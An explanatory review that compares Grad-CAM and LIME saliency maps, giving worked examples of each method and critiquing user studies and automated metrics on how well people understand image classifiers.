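# Grad-CAM versus LIME: which helps people understand image classifiers?

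## How Grad-CAM and LIME work, and how understanding is tested

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and scores each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "acoustic guitar". Its answer is the class with the highest score. The classifiers in the user studies are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass the image through many layers of learned filters. These networks contain millions of numbers, and nobody can read the reason for an answer directly from them. A saliency map gives a partial explanation by marking the image regions that an explanation method identifies as responsible for the classifier's decision.

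Grad-CAM and LIME are two of the most common methods for making saliency maps. Both appeared in 2016, and in April 2025 Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, counted roughly 23,000 Google Scholar citations for each. Grad-CAM uses signals from inside the network, while LIME covers parts of the image and records how the score changes, which requires no access to the network's internals. The two methods produce different-looking maps and require different choices from the researcher, and both differences matter when user studies disagree.

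### Grad-CAM, step by step

A convolutional layer turns the image into a stack of feature maps. Each map is a small grid of numbers that are high where one learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel rim, is present and low elsewhere. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so its top-left number corresponds to the top left of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used the last convolutional layer in *Grad-CAM* because they expected it to offer the best compromise between capturing meaning and preserving location. Earlier layers respond to local detail, and the fully connected layers that often follow lose the spatial layout.

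The calculation starts from one class, say "cat", and its score before the network converts scores into probabilities. Backpropagation, the same procedure that engineers use to train networks, gives the gradient of that score with respect to every number in every feature map. A gradient is a rate of change: here, how much the cat score would rise if that one number rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, which leaves one weight per map:

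$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_m}$$

Here $y$ is the score for the chosen class, $A^k$ is feature map number $k$, $n$ is its number of cells, and $m$ runs over those cells one by one. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together, and replaces every negative total with zero (the ReLU function):

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

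A toy case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose the layer has only two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose also that the gradients of the cat score are these:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.4&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1&-0.3\\-0.2&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

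The averages are 0.3 and −0.2, so the first pattern counts for "cat" and the second against it. The top-left cell of the sum is 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 1.2. The top-right cell is 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, and the two bottom cells come to −0.4 and −0.6. ReLU sets the bottom row to zero:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0.1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The map marks the top-left quarter of the picture, but averaging removes differences in the gradient between locations. In the first feature map, the gradient was 0.6 in one corner and zero in another, and after averaging every cell gets the same 0.3. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight as a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network, so the heatmap is an approximation even before anyone enlarges it.

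The last step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the photo. In VGG-16, one of the networks in the original paper, the grid is 14 by 14 for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Bilinear interpolation stretches the grid by blending neighbouring values. Software then usually overlays the result on the photo, with high values in warm colours and low values in cold ones. The soft edges of a Grad-CAM heatmap come from this blending and carry no information about an object's outline. Thin objects can be lost altogether. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as the starting point for a system that outlines objects, it missed some bicycles, and they suspected that the coarse grid was the cause.

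They also tested whether the ReLU step improves the maps. They drew a box around the brightest region of each map and compared it with the box that people had drawn around the object. The error rate was 59.65% with ReLU and 74.98% without it, probably because negative cells tend to belong to other things in the picture. This tests whether the map highlights the object, but a classifier may rely on the background. Because ReLU removes negative values, a standard Grad-CAM map also contains no evidence against a class.

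The choice of layer changes a Grad-CAM map more than any other setting. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from shallower layers were progressively worse at locating the object. In a 200-layer network, neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, with bigger differences where the grid size changes. Once the researcher has fixed the layer, the same image and network give the same map every time. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), a study of how explanation methods react to their settings, classes methods of this type as "exact" for this reason.

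The user studies also include two methods related to Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation traces the score back to the pixels and lets only positive signals through, producing maps that look like edge drawings. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM heatmap, which leaves fine lines only inside the highlighted region. The distinction matters because participants in the original Grad-CAM paper's human experiments saw Guided Grad-CAM and never the plain heatmap.

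### LIME, step by step

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which is designed to work with any classifier, whether of text, tables or images. For images, a segmentation algorithm first divides the photo into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that LIME treats as single units. LIME then makes many copies of the photo, each with a random set of superpixels hidden under grey or some other filling. The classifier scores every copy, and LIME fits a simple linear model that estimates the score from which superpixels are visible. LIME uses each superpixel's weight in this model as the measure of its importance.

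In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the original photo, $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are visible in that copy, and $f(z)$ is the classifier's score for it. The proximity weight $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ makes copies close to the original count for more, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ a width that the researcher chooses. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, keeps the explanation short. In the original paper, it allows at most $K$ superpixels to have non-zero weights, with $K=10$ for the example photo.

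The software most people run differs slightly from this. According to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021), the default package segments the image with the quickshift algorithm, fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour and makes 1,000 copies. It fits the linear model by ridge regression, which mildly penalises large weights. The user usually sees the five superpixels with the highest positive weights.

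Suppose a photo has three superpixels: a cat's head, its body and some grass. There are eight possible copies, and an invented classifier gives them these probabilities of "cat". The last column shows the proximity weights from the package's formula.

| Visible superpixels | Probability of "cat" | Proximity weight |
|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| head, body | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| head, grass | 0.70 | 0.76 |
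| body, grass | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| head | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| body | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| grass | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| none | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

If all copies count equally, each superpixel's weight is the average probability when it is visible minus the average when it is hidden. For the head, this is 0.78 minus 0.16, or 0.62. The same calculation gives 0.22 for the body and 0.04 for the grass. With the proximity weights (and leaving out the ridge penalty), the results are 0.61, 0.21 and 0.04. They change little because each superpixel adds roughly the same amount to the probability whether or not the others are visible. A display limited to one superpixel would show only the cat's head.

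Real classifiers are more complicated. Garreau and Mardaoui analyzed a detector that fires only when a complete shape is visible. If the segmentation splits the shape across $p$ superpixels, LIME gives each one a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 0.5 for two superpixels and 0.125 for four. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the segmentation.

### How much the settings change a LIME map

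With a hundred superpixels there are $2^{100}$ possible copies, so LIME uses a random sample of about a thousand. The researcher therefore chooses, knowingly or not, the segmentation, the number of copies, and the random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices).

Segmentation looks like the biggest of these. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019), a case study on biological images, compared the default algorithm, quickshift, with three others. The regions that LIME marked varied strongly between algorithms, and the quickshift maps agreed least with the regions a human had marked. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) ran LIME repeatedly on a classifier of scanned documents and measured how well the rankings of the regions agreed between runs, where 1 means the identical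 order. Agreement was 0.43 with quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC, another common algorithm, and 0.98 with a plain 4 by 4 grid. Agreement rose with more copies and fell with more segments. Invoices and forms differ greatly from the photographs in most user studies, and sixteen large squares are easy to rank consistently, so the exact figures probably don't generalize well.

Their second result is more worrying for anyone who tests LIME on people. Many documents in this collection have an identification code that reveals their class, and classifiers learn to use it. When the segments followed the boxes of printed text, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC superpixels, the code reached the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. A participant shown the SLIC version would have had almost no chance of discovering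 that the classifier relied on the code, and researchers would have recorded this as a failure of LIME rather than of the segmentation.

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested more than 300 combinations of settings for LIME and similar methods on ordinary photographs. They scored the maps by faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the classifier used. Segmentation and sampling affected the scores a lot, while replacing LIME's linear fit with another method's formula made little difference on average. With random masks, LIME's score rose from 6.8 with 50 copies to 24.1 with 400, but only to 25.8 with 4,000 or more. These images had at most about 49 segments, and the default package often produces more.

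When a photo is divided into many superpixels, LIME hardly ever samples copies close to the original, even though it is supposed to describe the classifier's behaviour there. It hides each superpixel with probability one half, so with 100 superpixels nearly every copy has about 50 missing. The chance of drawing a copy with 25 or fewer missing is below one in a million. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) examines the effect for 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and finds that explanations become more "confused" as the number grows.

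LIME's maps of images have proved sensitive to the random seed, although Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method "fairly robust to sampling noise". Bansal and colleagues reran LIME with default settings on a photo of a match and got a different map by changing only the seed. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) compared the top 20 superpixels across ten seeds on 100 photos. The overlap score was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, so two runs shared roughly 11 of their 20 superpixels. They attribute this to proximity weights so small that the ridge penalty outweighs the data.

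That figure may be too pessimistic for the standard package. The formula of Tan and colleagues measures distance by the number of hidden superpixels, so a copy with half of its 20 superpixels hidden gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$. The package, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe it, uses the cosine distance instead, which gives the same copy a weight of about 0.5. The size of the instability therefore depends on details that user studies do not always report. There is little doubt that the instability exists. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list it among LIME's main known problems in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of the method and its variants. They add that a viewer who notices the instability cannot know whether it comes from the method or from the classifier.

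The filling also matters. If the replacement colour resembles the superpixel, hiding the superpixel changes little, so its weight drops towards zero however important it was. In *ExpLIMEable*, Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues built an interactive tool for exploring such choices on brain scans. They prepared 36 different LIME explanations for each of six images, and a user study could have presented any of these explanations as "LIME".

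A small study by Tan and colleagues hints that people notice LIME's instability. Participants rated maps from LIME and from the researchers' more stable variant on a scale of 1 to 5, with ten people in each of two tests. When the classifier was right, LIME averaged 2.96 and the variant 3.37. When it was wrong, the averages were 2.33 and 3.42. Ten people's opinions are weak evidence, but the second gap is large given that the variant essentially changes only the sampling.

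### What the viewer sees

A Grad-CAM map normally shows the whole photo under a colour tint that varies with each region's importance. The viewer can tell the most important region from a moderately important one and still see the rest of the object for context. But the tint is imprecise. A red glow over a dog's head could mean the classifier relied on the ears, the eyes or the collar.

The usual LIME picture shows a few sharply outlined superpixels and blanks out the rest. The outlines come from the segmentation algorithm, not the classifier, so they can make the explanation look more precise than it is. The chosen superpixels need not touch each other, and a display that only shows or hides them doesn't show their order of importance. However, LIME can also mark evidence against a class, typically in red, with evidence for it in green.

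Much of this contrast comes from how the explanations are displayed. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) assigns each superpixel's weight to all of its pixels and shows LIME as a full-size heatmap. A Grad-CAM map could likewise be thresholded to show only its hottest regions. When a study finds that people do better with one method, the cause may be the explanation or how it is drawn, because the usual comparison changes both.

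### What counts as understanding

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they set tasks. Five kinds are common in this field.

The first is estimating accuracy. Kares and colleagues showed participants three photos of one class with their saliency maps and asked what percentage of photos in that class the classifier gets right. The score is the difference between the answer and the true figure, so an answer of 70% when the true figure is 85% is an error of 15 points.

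Error spotting tests people on single images. In the same experiment, participants judged whether the classifier would get each of six more photos of the class right. Output prediction is similar, but people have to give the classifier's actual answer, right or wrong. For example, someone who expects the classifier to mistake a husky for a wolf has to say "wolf".

*Eye into AI*, an online game by Morrison, Jain and colleagues (2023), instead has people name an object from fragments of an image. Players see the pieces one at a time, starting with the most important, and guess after each one what the image shows. In one example with LIME, a player guesses boat, house and school before the fourth piece leads to "train". Players succeed when the pieces are recognisable to a human, and they are never asked about the classifier's behaviour.

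The simplest method is self-report, in which people rate their trust or satisfaction. Kares and colleagues' measures included an eight-item satisfaction scale with statements such as "the saliency maps are useful to evaluate the classifier." A rating measures how helpful the map feels, but people can feel they understand a system whose behavior they would fail to predict.

A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photos, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal. A participant who saw maps marking the snow and fully worked out this rule would predict the classifier's outputs very well, including its wrong answer for a husky in snow. But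 in a fragment game, she would see only a few white patches and couldn't tell which animal was in the photo.

Her accuracy estimate could also be wrong. Accuracy on wolves depends on how many wolf photos contain snow, which a saliency map doesn't show. If nine in ten do, the classifier gets about 90% of wolves right, even though it relies on the snow. A participant who notices this and estimates 40% scores far worse than one who noticed nothing and estimated 85%.

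### Terms for reading the studies

In a between-participants design, each person sees only one method and the researcher compares groups, while in a within-participants design each person sees both. A within-participants design needs fewer people because everyone serves as their own comparison, but learning can carry over from one method to the other. For example, someone who has discovered the snow with Grad-CAM will then find it with LIME too.

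Chance level is the score that guessing at random would produce, which is 50% for a choice between "right" and "wrong". But if the classifier gets 80% of the photos right, a participant who always answers "right" also scores 80% without looking at any map.

In a no-explanation baseline, people do the same task without any saliency map. Without this baseline, a study can show that Grad-CAM beats LIME but not whether either helps. The snow experiment had something like a baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues first showed 27 people ten photos with the classifier's answers, then the same photos with LIME maps. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Everyone saw the maps second, so part of the change could come from seeing the photos again and being asked the same question twice, though that is unlikely to explain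 all of it.

A placebo map looks like an explanation but carries no information about the classifier. It might, for example, mark regions at random. It separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of seeing something colourful. Morrison and colleagues argue that each method needs its own random version, because players may guess correctly from the visual style alone. A random blob and a random set of superpixels reveal different amounts of a photo.

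Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Kares and colleagues aimed for a power of 0.80, a common target, and calculated that they needed 174 people for three groups. When a study with much lower power finds no difference between Grad-CAM and LIME, the result is weak evidence that they are equally good.

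## Experiments in which users judge how accurate a classifier is

In 2025, Kares and colleagues tested how well saliency maps help people judge how often an image classifier is right. They gave separate groups maps made with Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, and the Grad-CAM group did best by a small margin. The margin is hard to interpret because no group worked without maps and the original photo showed through more clearly with some methods than with others. Two other lines of research on similar questions help narrow down the explanation.

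### How Kares and colleagues set up the test

Kares and colleagues recruited graduates in information or communication technology through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Of the 175 people who finished, one withdrew their data and six turned out to have no bachelor's degree, which left 168. About half had no experience with saliency maps.

Each person saw one randomly assigned method. Everyone read an introduction to saliency maps and a page on their assigned method, then answered three multiple-choice questions. Anyone who made a mistake had to reread the texts, and a second failure ended their session.

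The texts also told people that the classifier is probably working well if the map highlights distinctive features of the animal, such as its face, and may be performing poorly if the map highlights the background. One of the three questions tested this rule, so everyone who reached the main task knew it. The experiment therefore measured both how well people could apply the rule and how well the rule works. The rule would fail for the wolf classifier that relies on snow, because that classifier is right most of the time even though it uses the background.

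The classifier was ResNet50, a standard CNN, and the photos came from ImageNet, a large public collection with 1,000 classes. Kares and colleagues drew 12 classes at random. For each class, participants estimated accuracy from three photos with maps and then did the error-spotting task on six more. These six had no maps, because the error-spotting page was identical in all three groups. Participants had to work out from the first three maps how the classifier would handle the other six photos.

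### A small advantage for Grad-CAM

Each participant made 12 estimates and 72 judgements of single photos. The averages were as follows.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in accuracy estimates (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements of single photos | 37% | 39% | 40% |

LIME users' estimates of the classifier's accuracy were 3.2 points further from the truth than Grad-CAM users' (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.1). On single photos, LIME users' error rate was 3 percentage points higher (interval 1 to 6). The average LIME user got about 29 of 72 photos wrong, and the average Grad-CAM user got about 27 wrong.

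Guided backpropagation fell between Grad-CAM and LIME. Its gap to Grad-CAM was 2.2 points on the estimates, but the interval starts at 0.2, which is weak evidence of a difference when a study makes several comparisons. On single photos, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Guided backpropagation and LIME did not differ clearly on either measure.

The 3.2-point gap between Grad-CAM and LIME looks larger when compared with the variation between participants. The published intervals imply that participants' average errors had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the gap is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, which statisticians would call a medium effect. But for somebody choosing a method, an estimate that is off by 18 points is hardly more useful than one that is off by 21.

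The intervals also account only for variation between participants. All participants saw the same 12 classes, and a different set might have produced a larger gap or none.

The two groups gave similar ratings for satisfaction and trust. On a five-point scale, Grad-CAM users rated their satisfaction with the maps at 3.98 and LIME users at 3.87. Trust in the maps was 3.35 and 3.41 respectively, and trust in the classifier was 3.22 and 3.27. The intervals rule out a satisfaction gap of more than about a third of a point in Grad-CAM's favour. Participants were also overconfident. Although 96% agreed that they understood well how to evaluate classifiers with saliency maps, participants went on to misjudge more than a third of the photos.

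### Did the maps help at all?

The experiment had no baseline condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether Grad-CAM helped people, LIME misled them, or both sets of maps were worse than none.

If the 12 true accuracies were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, someone who saw no maps and answered 75% every time would be off by 12.5 points on average, compared with 18.1 for the Grad-CAM group. The accuracies would have to range from about 28% to 100% for a constant guess at the midpoint to do as badly. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who didn't know the right constant to guess. But the paper does not list the true accuracies, and without them an error of 18 points is not evidence that anyone learned anything from the maps.

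The single photos raise a similar problem. Kares and colleagues describe error rates of 37 to 40% as only slightly better than chance, meaning a coin toss. But if ResNet50 classified at least 46 of the 72 photos correctly, someone who always answered "right" would have made fewer errors than the average Grad-CAM user.

Participants would probably have made fewer mistakes by always answering "right". Kares and colleagues don't mention balancing right and wrong cases in their methods section or appendix, and a random sample would contain mostly photos that the classifier gets right. *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an ImageNet accuracy of 71.6% for VGG-16, an older network that is generally weaker than ResNet50. At that rate, always answering "right" would produce about 20 mistakes, compared with 27 for participants using Grad-CAM and 29 for those using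 LIME. The classifier's accuracy could be lower on the 12 classes in the study, however, and if Kares and colleagues did balance the photos, the strategy would produce 36 mistakes and the participants would look much better by comparison.

### Why Grad-CAM came out ahead

Kares and colleagues acknowledge that differences in how the maps were displayed could explain part of the result. Grad-CAM users saw the original photo clearly under the colours, while the photo was only faintly visible in the LIME maps and absent from the guided backpropagation maps. The researchers say this may have spared Grad-CAM users the effort of matching the map to the picture.

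They reply that each method was shown in its usual way, that every group had the original photo directly above the map, and that earlier studies also favoured Grad-CAM. They add that the groups gave similar trust and satisfaction ratings, which might mean the background photo had little effect. This last argument is weak because the ratings did not reflect the difference in performance either, so there is no reason to expect them to reflect its cause.

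The groups may have differed too. The published intervals imply that about 47 people used Grad-CAM, 50 used guided backpropagation and 69 used LIME. Random assignment with equal odds would produce groups this uneven about one time in thirteen, so the imbalance could be due to chance. It could also have arisen because the comprehension questions removed more people from some groups than from others, in which case the remaining Grad-CAM users might have been slightly more capable to begin with. The paper doesn't report how many people each group lost this way. It also doesn't explain why it gives a final sample of 168 when its results tables have 166, though two people could hardly change the result.

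Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered a prediction that guided backpropagation would come first on both performance and ratings, because they believed that human vision favours edges over surfaces. They later decided that the literature was more mixed than they had thought and replaced the prediction with open questions, a change they disclose in a footnote. Grad-CAM's advantage was therefore a surprise, which makes bias in its favour less likely. But it also means that nobody has yet predicted this result and then confirmed it with the same task.

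Kares and colleagues acknowledge that the technology graduates in their sample are not typical users. They defend this choice by arguing that such people are the most likely to encounter saliency maps at work, and they suspect that laypeople would do worse. The sample limits how far the error rates generalise, but it doesn't by itself favour either method.

### Insight or optimism?

Grad-CAM may also have improved people's estimates by making them more optimistic about the classifier, without helping them understand it. Kares and colleagues report how far estimates were from the truth but not whether they were too high or too low. If the classifier was right on most photos, anything that made people more optimistic would also have made their estimates more accurate. Grad-CAM could easily have this effect, because a smooth highlight over an animal fits the rule from the instructions, whereas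 LIME often marks a few separate patches, one of which may well fall on the grass.

An earlier experiment shows the same pattern. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested six kinds of explanation on 139 people, mostly from a university. Participants saw a photo, its true label and one explanation, and judged whether the classifier had been right without seeing its answer. For each kind of explanation, they judged two photos that the classifier had got right and two that it had got wrong, so giving the same answer every time would score 50%.

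This experiment also removed the difference in display by presenting all the saliency maps, including LIME's, as heatmaps in the same colours on top of the original photo. Participants judged correctly 60.3% of the time with Grad-CAM and 54.5% with LIME. Because Grad-CAM kept an advantage when both methods looked alike, the background photo is unlikely to fully explain the later result.

Most of that advantage came from one kind of photo:

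| | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the classifier was right | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| Correct judgements when the classifier was wrong | 42.1% | 50.0% |
| All photos | 60.3% | 54.5% |

People said the classifier was right about 68% of the time with Grad-CAM and about 55% of the time with LIME. When the classifier was wrong, Grad-CAM users judged it correctly less than half the time.

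If the same people had behaved the same way with a set in which the classifier was right on three photos out of four, they would have scored 69% with Grad-CAM and 57% with LIME. The gap would have grown from 6 points to more than 12, although nobody had understood the classifier any better. Something like this may have happened in the experiment by Kares and colleagues, since ResNet50 probably classified most of their photos correctly. Their raw data could settle this, since it would only take each group's average estimate and the average true accuracy.

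Optimism can't explain the whole result of Labarta and colleagues, because it doesn't raise the overall score in a balanced set. The remaining 6-point gap is uncertain, and they conclude that all the saliency maps were about equally helpful. A rough calculation from their published effect sizes gives an interval for the gap of about half a point to 11 points, if a person's scores with the two methods are unrelated. With 15 possible pairs among six methods, an interval that comes this close to zero is weak evidence. Still, the gap is in the same direction as the 2025 result, and it fits a small real advantage for Grad-CAM better than no advantage.

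The best explanation in that study was the classifier's confidence scores for its top three answers. When photos came with these scores, people judged correctly 69.8% of the time, significantly more often than with any of the maps.

### Choosing the most accurate of three classifiers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues made the task easier by asking participants to pick which of three classifiers they expected to be most accurate on new photos, rather than to estimate a percentage. The classifiers were AlexNet, VGG-16 and the Swin Transformer, which classify 56.5%, 71.6% and 84.1% of ImageNet photos correctly. Each of the five questions showed one photo on which all three classifiers gave the same answer, with a saliency map for each classifier, so participants had only the maps to judge by. Guessing would give a score of 33%.

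The study mainly tested a chatbot that answers questions about saliency maps. None of its 60 participants had taken part in research on explainable AI. They took the test before and after a 15-minute session, in which some talked to one of two chatbots and the rest read about the maps on their own. The scores from before the session measure how people did with the maps alone. Each method had 15 users, in three groups of five.

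| Method | Correct choices before any conversation | Range across the three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 76–80% |
| SHAP | 47% | 44–48% |
| LIME | 36% | 36% |
| Integrated gradients | 21% | 20–24% |

Users who saw Grad-CAM explanations judged the classifier's accuracy well, while those who saw LIME explanations did little better than guessing.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found almost the same thing with more people. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, divided 120 participants between the two methods. Before any conversation, the two Grad-CAM groups chose correctly 81% and 82% of the time, and the two LIME groups 37% and 38%. Half of the participants then discussed the maps with what they believed was a chatbot but was a human expert. This raised the share of correct choices from 38% to 53% for LIME users and from 82% to 92% for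 Grad-CAM users. LIME users who had expert help still did far worse than Grad-CAM users who had none, so unfamiliarity with LIME can explain only part of the gap.

A gap of more than 40 points is much larger than the difference of two photos in 72 that Kares and colleagues found between the methods. The gap is probably this large mainly because of how the researchers picked the photos. They generated maps for many ImageNet photos and kept those on which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable-looking maps. They defined a reasonable map as one that marks several features typical of the class and leaves out the background. Participants who shared this idea of a good map would choose correctly. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well Grad-CAM or LIME reveals accuracy on unselected photos.

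The researchers acknowledge this. They wanted to know whether people can use a saliency map when it contains useful information, not to evaluate the methods themselves. But they also selected the photos separately for each method, so Grad-CAM and LIME users answered questions about different photos, and the LIME questions may have been harder.

LIME's usual display might also have made its maps harder to judge. Grad-CAM will often highlight a wider area for a classifier that relies on a cat's head and body than for one that relies on an ear. LIME usually shows a fixed number of superpixels, so the marked area depends mostly on their size and much less on how many features the classifier used. This would make the researchers' definition of a good map easy to apply to Grad-CAM but difficult to apply to LIME.

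The right answer was also the same network in all five questions, so someone who recognized and preferred the look of that network's maps could get every question right. The five questions therefore provide less evidence than five independent ones would. This could also help explain why integrated gradients users scored below chance, if they consistently preferred the look of a weaker network's maps.

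In both experiments, however, people's ratings did not reflect their performance, as Kares and colleagues also found. In 2023, participants rated their understanding between 4.0 and 4.6 out of 7 before the conversation. These ratings did not differ significantly between the methods, although one group was choosing correctly more than twice as often as the other.

The 2025 results remain the most recent direct comparisons on this question, because newer user studies did not ask people to judge a classifier's accuracy. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named objects from partly masked photos and picked the clearest map. The study included Grad-CAM but not LIME. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps for trust and for how much they explained.

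### What the automated metrics measured

User studies are slow and expensive, so many researchers would like to replace them with automated metrics. Kares and colleagues scored their maps on seven such metrics and checked whether the scores matched what people could do.

Three of the metrics measure faithfulness. Deletion blackens a photo's pixels one by one, starting with those the map marks as most important, and measures how fast the classifier's probability for the class falls. A fast fall gives a low score, which is good. Insertion starts from a blurred photo and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. Monotonicity also adds pixels, but it measures how closely the rise in probability follows the values in the map.

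Average sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the photo is changed slightly. Entropy complexity and sparseness both measure whether the map concentrates on a few places or spreads over the whole photo. The last metric, the energy pointing game, is the share of the map's total intensity that falls inside the box people drew around the object.

| Metric | Better score | Grad-CAM | LIME | Guided backpropagation |
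|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | higher | **0.90** | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.127 | 0.128 | **0.069** |
| Monotonicity | higher | 0.73 | 0.49 | **0.83** |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.910 | **0.901** | 1.673 |
| Entropy complexity | lower | 10.5 | 10.1 | **9.3** |
| Sparseness | disputed | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Energy pointing game | higher | 0.39 | 0.41 | **0.44** |

Kares and colleagues treat a lower sparseness score as better, so Grad-CAM wins on that metric and guided backpropagation wins on four of the seven. This looks like a mistake. They calculated the score with the software package Quantus, which uses the Gini index, and that index is high when a few pixels hold most of the importance. DEEL-AI, which maintains another package with the same metric, lists higher scores as better. In the paper's table, guided backpropagation also has the most concentrated maps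 according to entropy complexity, and it would be odd for the same maps to be the least concentrated according to sparseness. If higher sparseness scores are better, guided backpropagation wins on five metrics, and Grad-CAM, the method that people used best, wins only on insertion.

Kares and colleagues then asked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. They tested each metric separately in each group, for a total of 21 tests, and found 12 significant associations. Better scores went with better estimates in five of these and with worse estimates in seven. Two of those seven involve sparseness and reverse when the direction of that metric is corrected, so the corrected totals are seven associations in the expected direction and five in the opposite direction.

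Some of the five are strange. In both the Grad-CAM and the LIME group, people made better estimates for classes whose maps were less stable, though it is hard to see why an unstable map would help. The LIME group also made worse estimates for classes with better insertion scores.

The statistical analysis may explain the reversed associations. Each metric had only 12 values per group, one for each class, but the analysis used hundreds of individual estimates. It accounted for some participants being better than others, but not for differences between classes. Any other property that makes a class easy to estimate can therefore look like an effect of the metric. For instance, if people generally guess around 80%, they will do well on every class where the true figure is near 80%, and whatever the maps for those classes have in common will seem to help. With 12 classes, a few such coincidences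 are almost certain, so the reversed associations are poor evidence that good scores make maps harder to understand.

The broader conclusion, that the method with the best metric scores was not the one people used best, doesn't depend on them. Colin and colleagues and the HIVE study, both from 2022, had already found that such scores are poor predictors of how well people do with Grad-CAM. One reason may be that the metrics neglect contrasts between classes, a criticism that Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) make of existing faithfulness metrics in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. Insertion and deletion, for example, test which pixels support "husky", but to foresee a mistake, a person needs to know what would make the classifier answer "wolf" instead.

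### Guided backpropagation and the sanity checks

A test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 gives another reason to distrust guided backpropagation's high scores. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers and compared the saliency maps from before and after. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. DEEL-AI's API documentation includes a version of this test and recommends looking for low similarity between the maps.

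Guided backpropagation is the best-known method to fail the randomisation test. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's upper layers, which combine simple patterns into classes, the method's maps stayed almost the same and mostly showed the edges in the photo. Grad-CAM passed, and it has passed again in recent work. When *AgroVisNet* (2026) randomised the final stages of a network that recognises plant diseases, the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform and no longer matched the leaf.

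An edge drawing can do well on several of the seven metrics without explaining anything or depending on which class the network chose. Its lines are thin, so it counts as concentrated. In a typical photo the object is in focus and the background is blurred, so most of the lines fall inside the box around the object, which raises the drawing's score in the energy pointing game. Blackening pixels along the edges also quickly destroys the object's outline, which probably improves the deletion score.

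Later critics have pointed out weaknesses in the randomisation test. A method that produced fresh noise every time would pass, because its maps would never resemble each other, so passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful. A partial failure can also be hard to interpret, because a network with random upper layers still has trained lower layers that detect edges and textures, and some similarity between the maps is therefore legitimate. A map that hardly changes is stronger evidence against the method.

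Kares and colleagues did not run this test, though they cite the paper by Adebayo and colleagues as an example of how researchers usually display such maps. Based on the seven metrics, they suggest that guided backpropagation may suit regulatory audits and safety-critical uses, where faithfulness matters most. They add that other studies favour Grad-CAM and that the evidence is inconclusive. The sanity checks make this suggestion risky. If an auditor used guided backpropagation on the classifier that recognises wolves by the snow, the map would probably show the wolf, because fur has many edges and snow has few, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on the animal.

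## An experiment in which users predict the classifier's answer from two explanations

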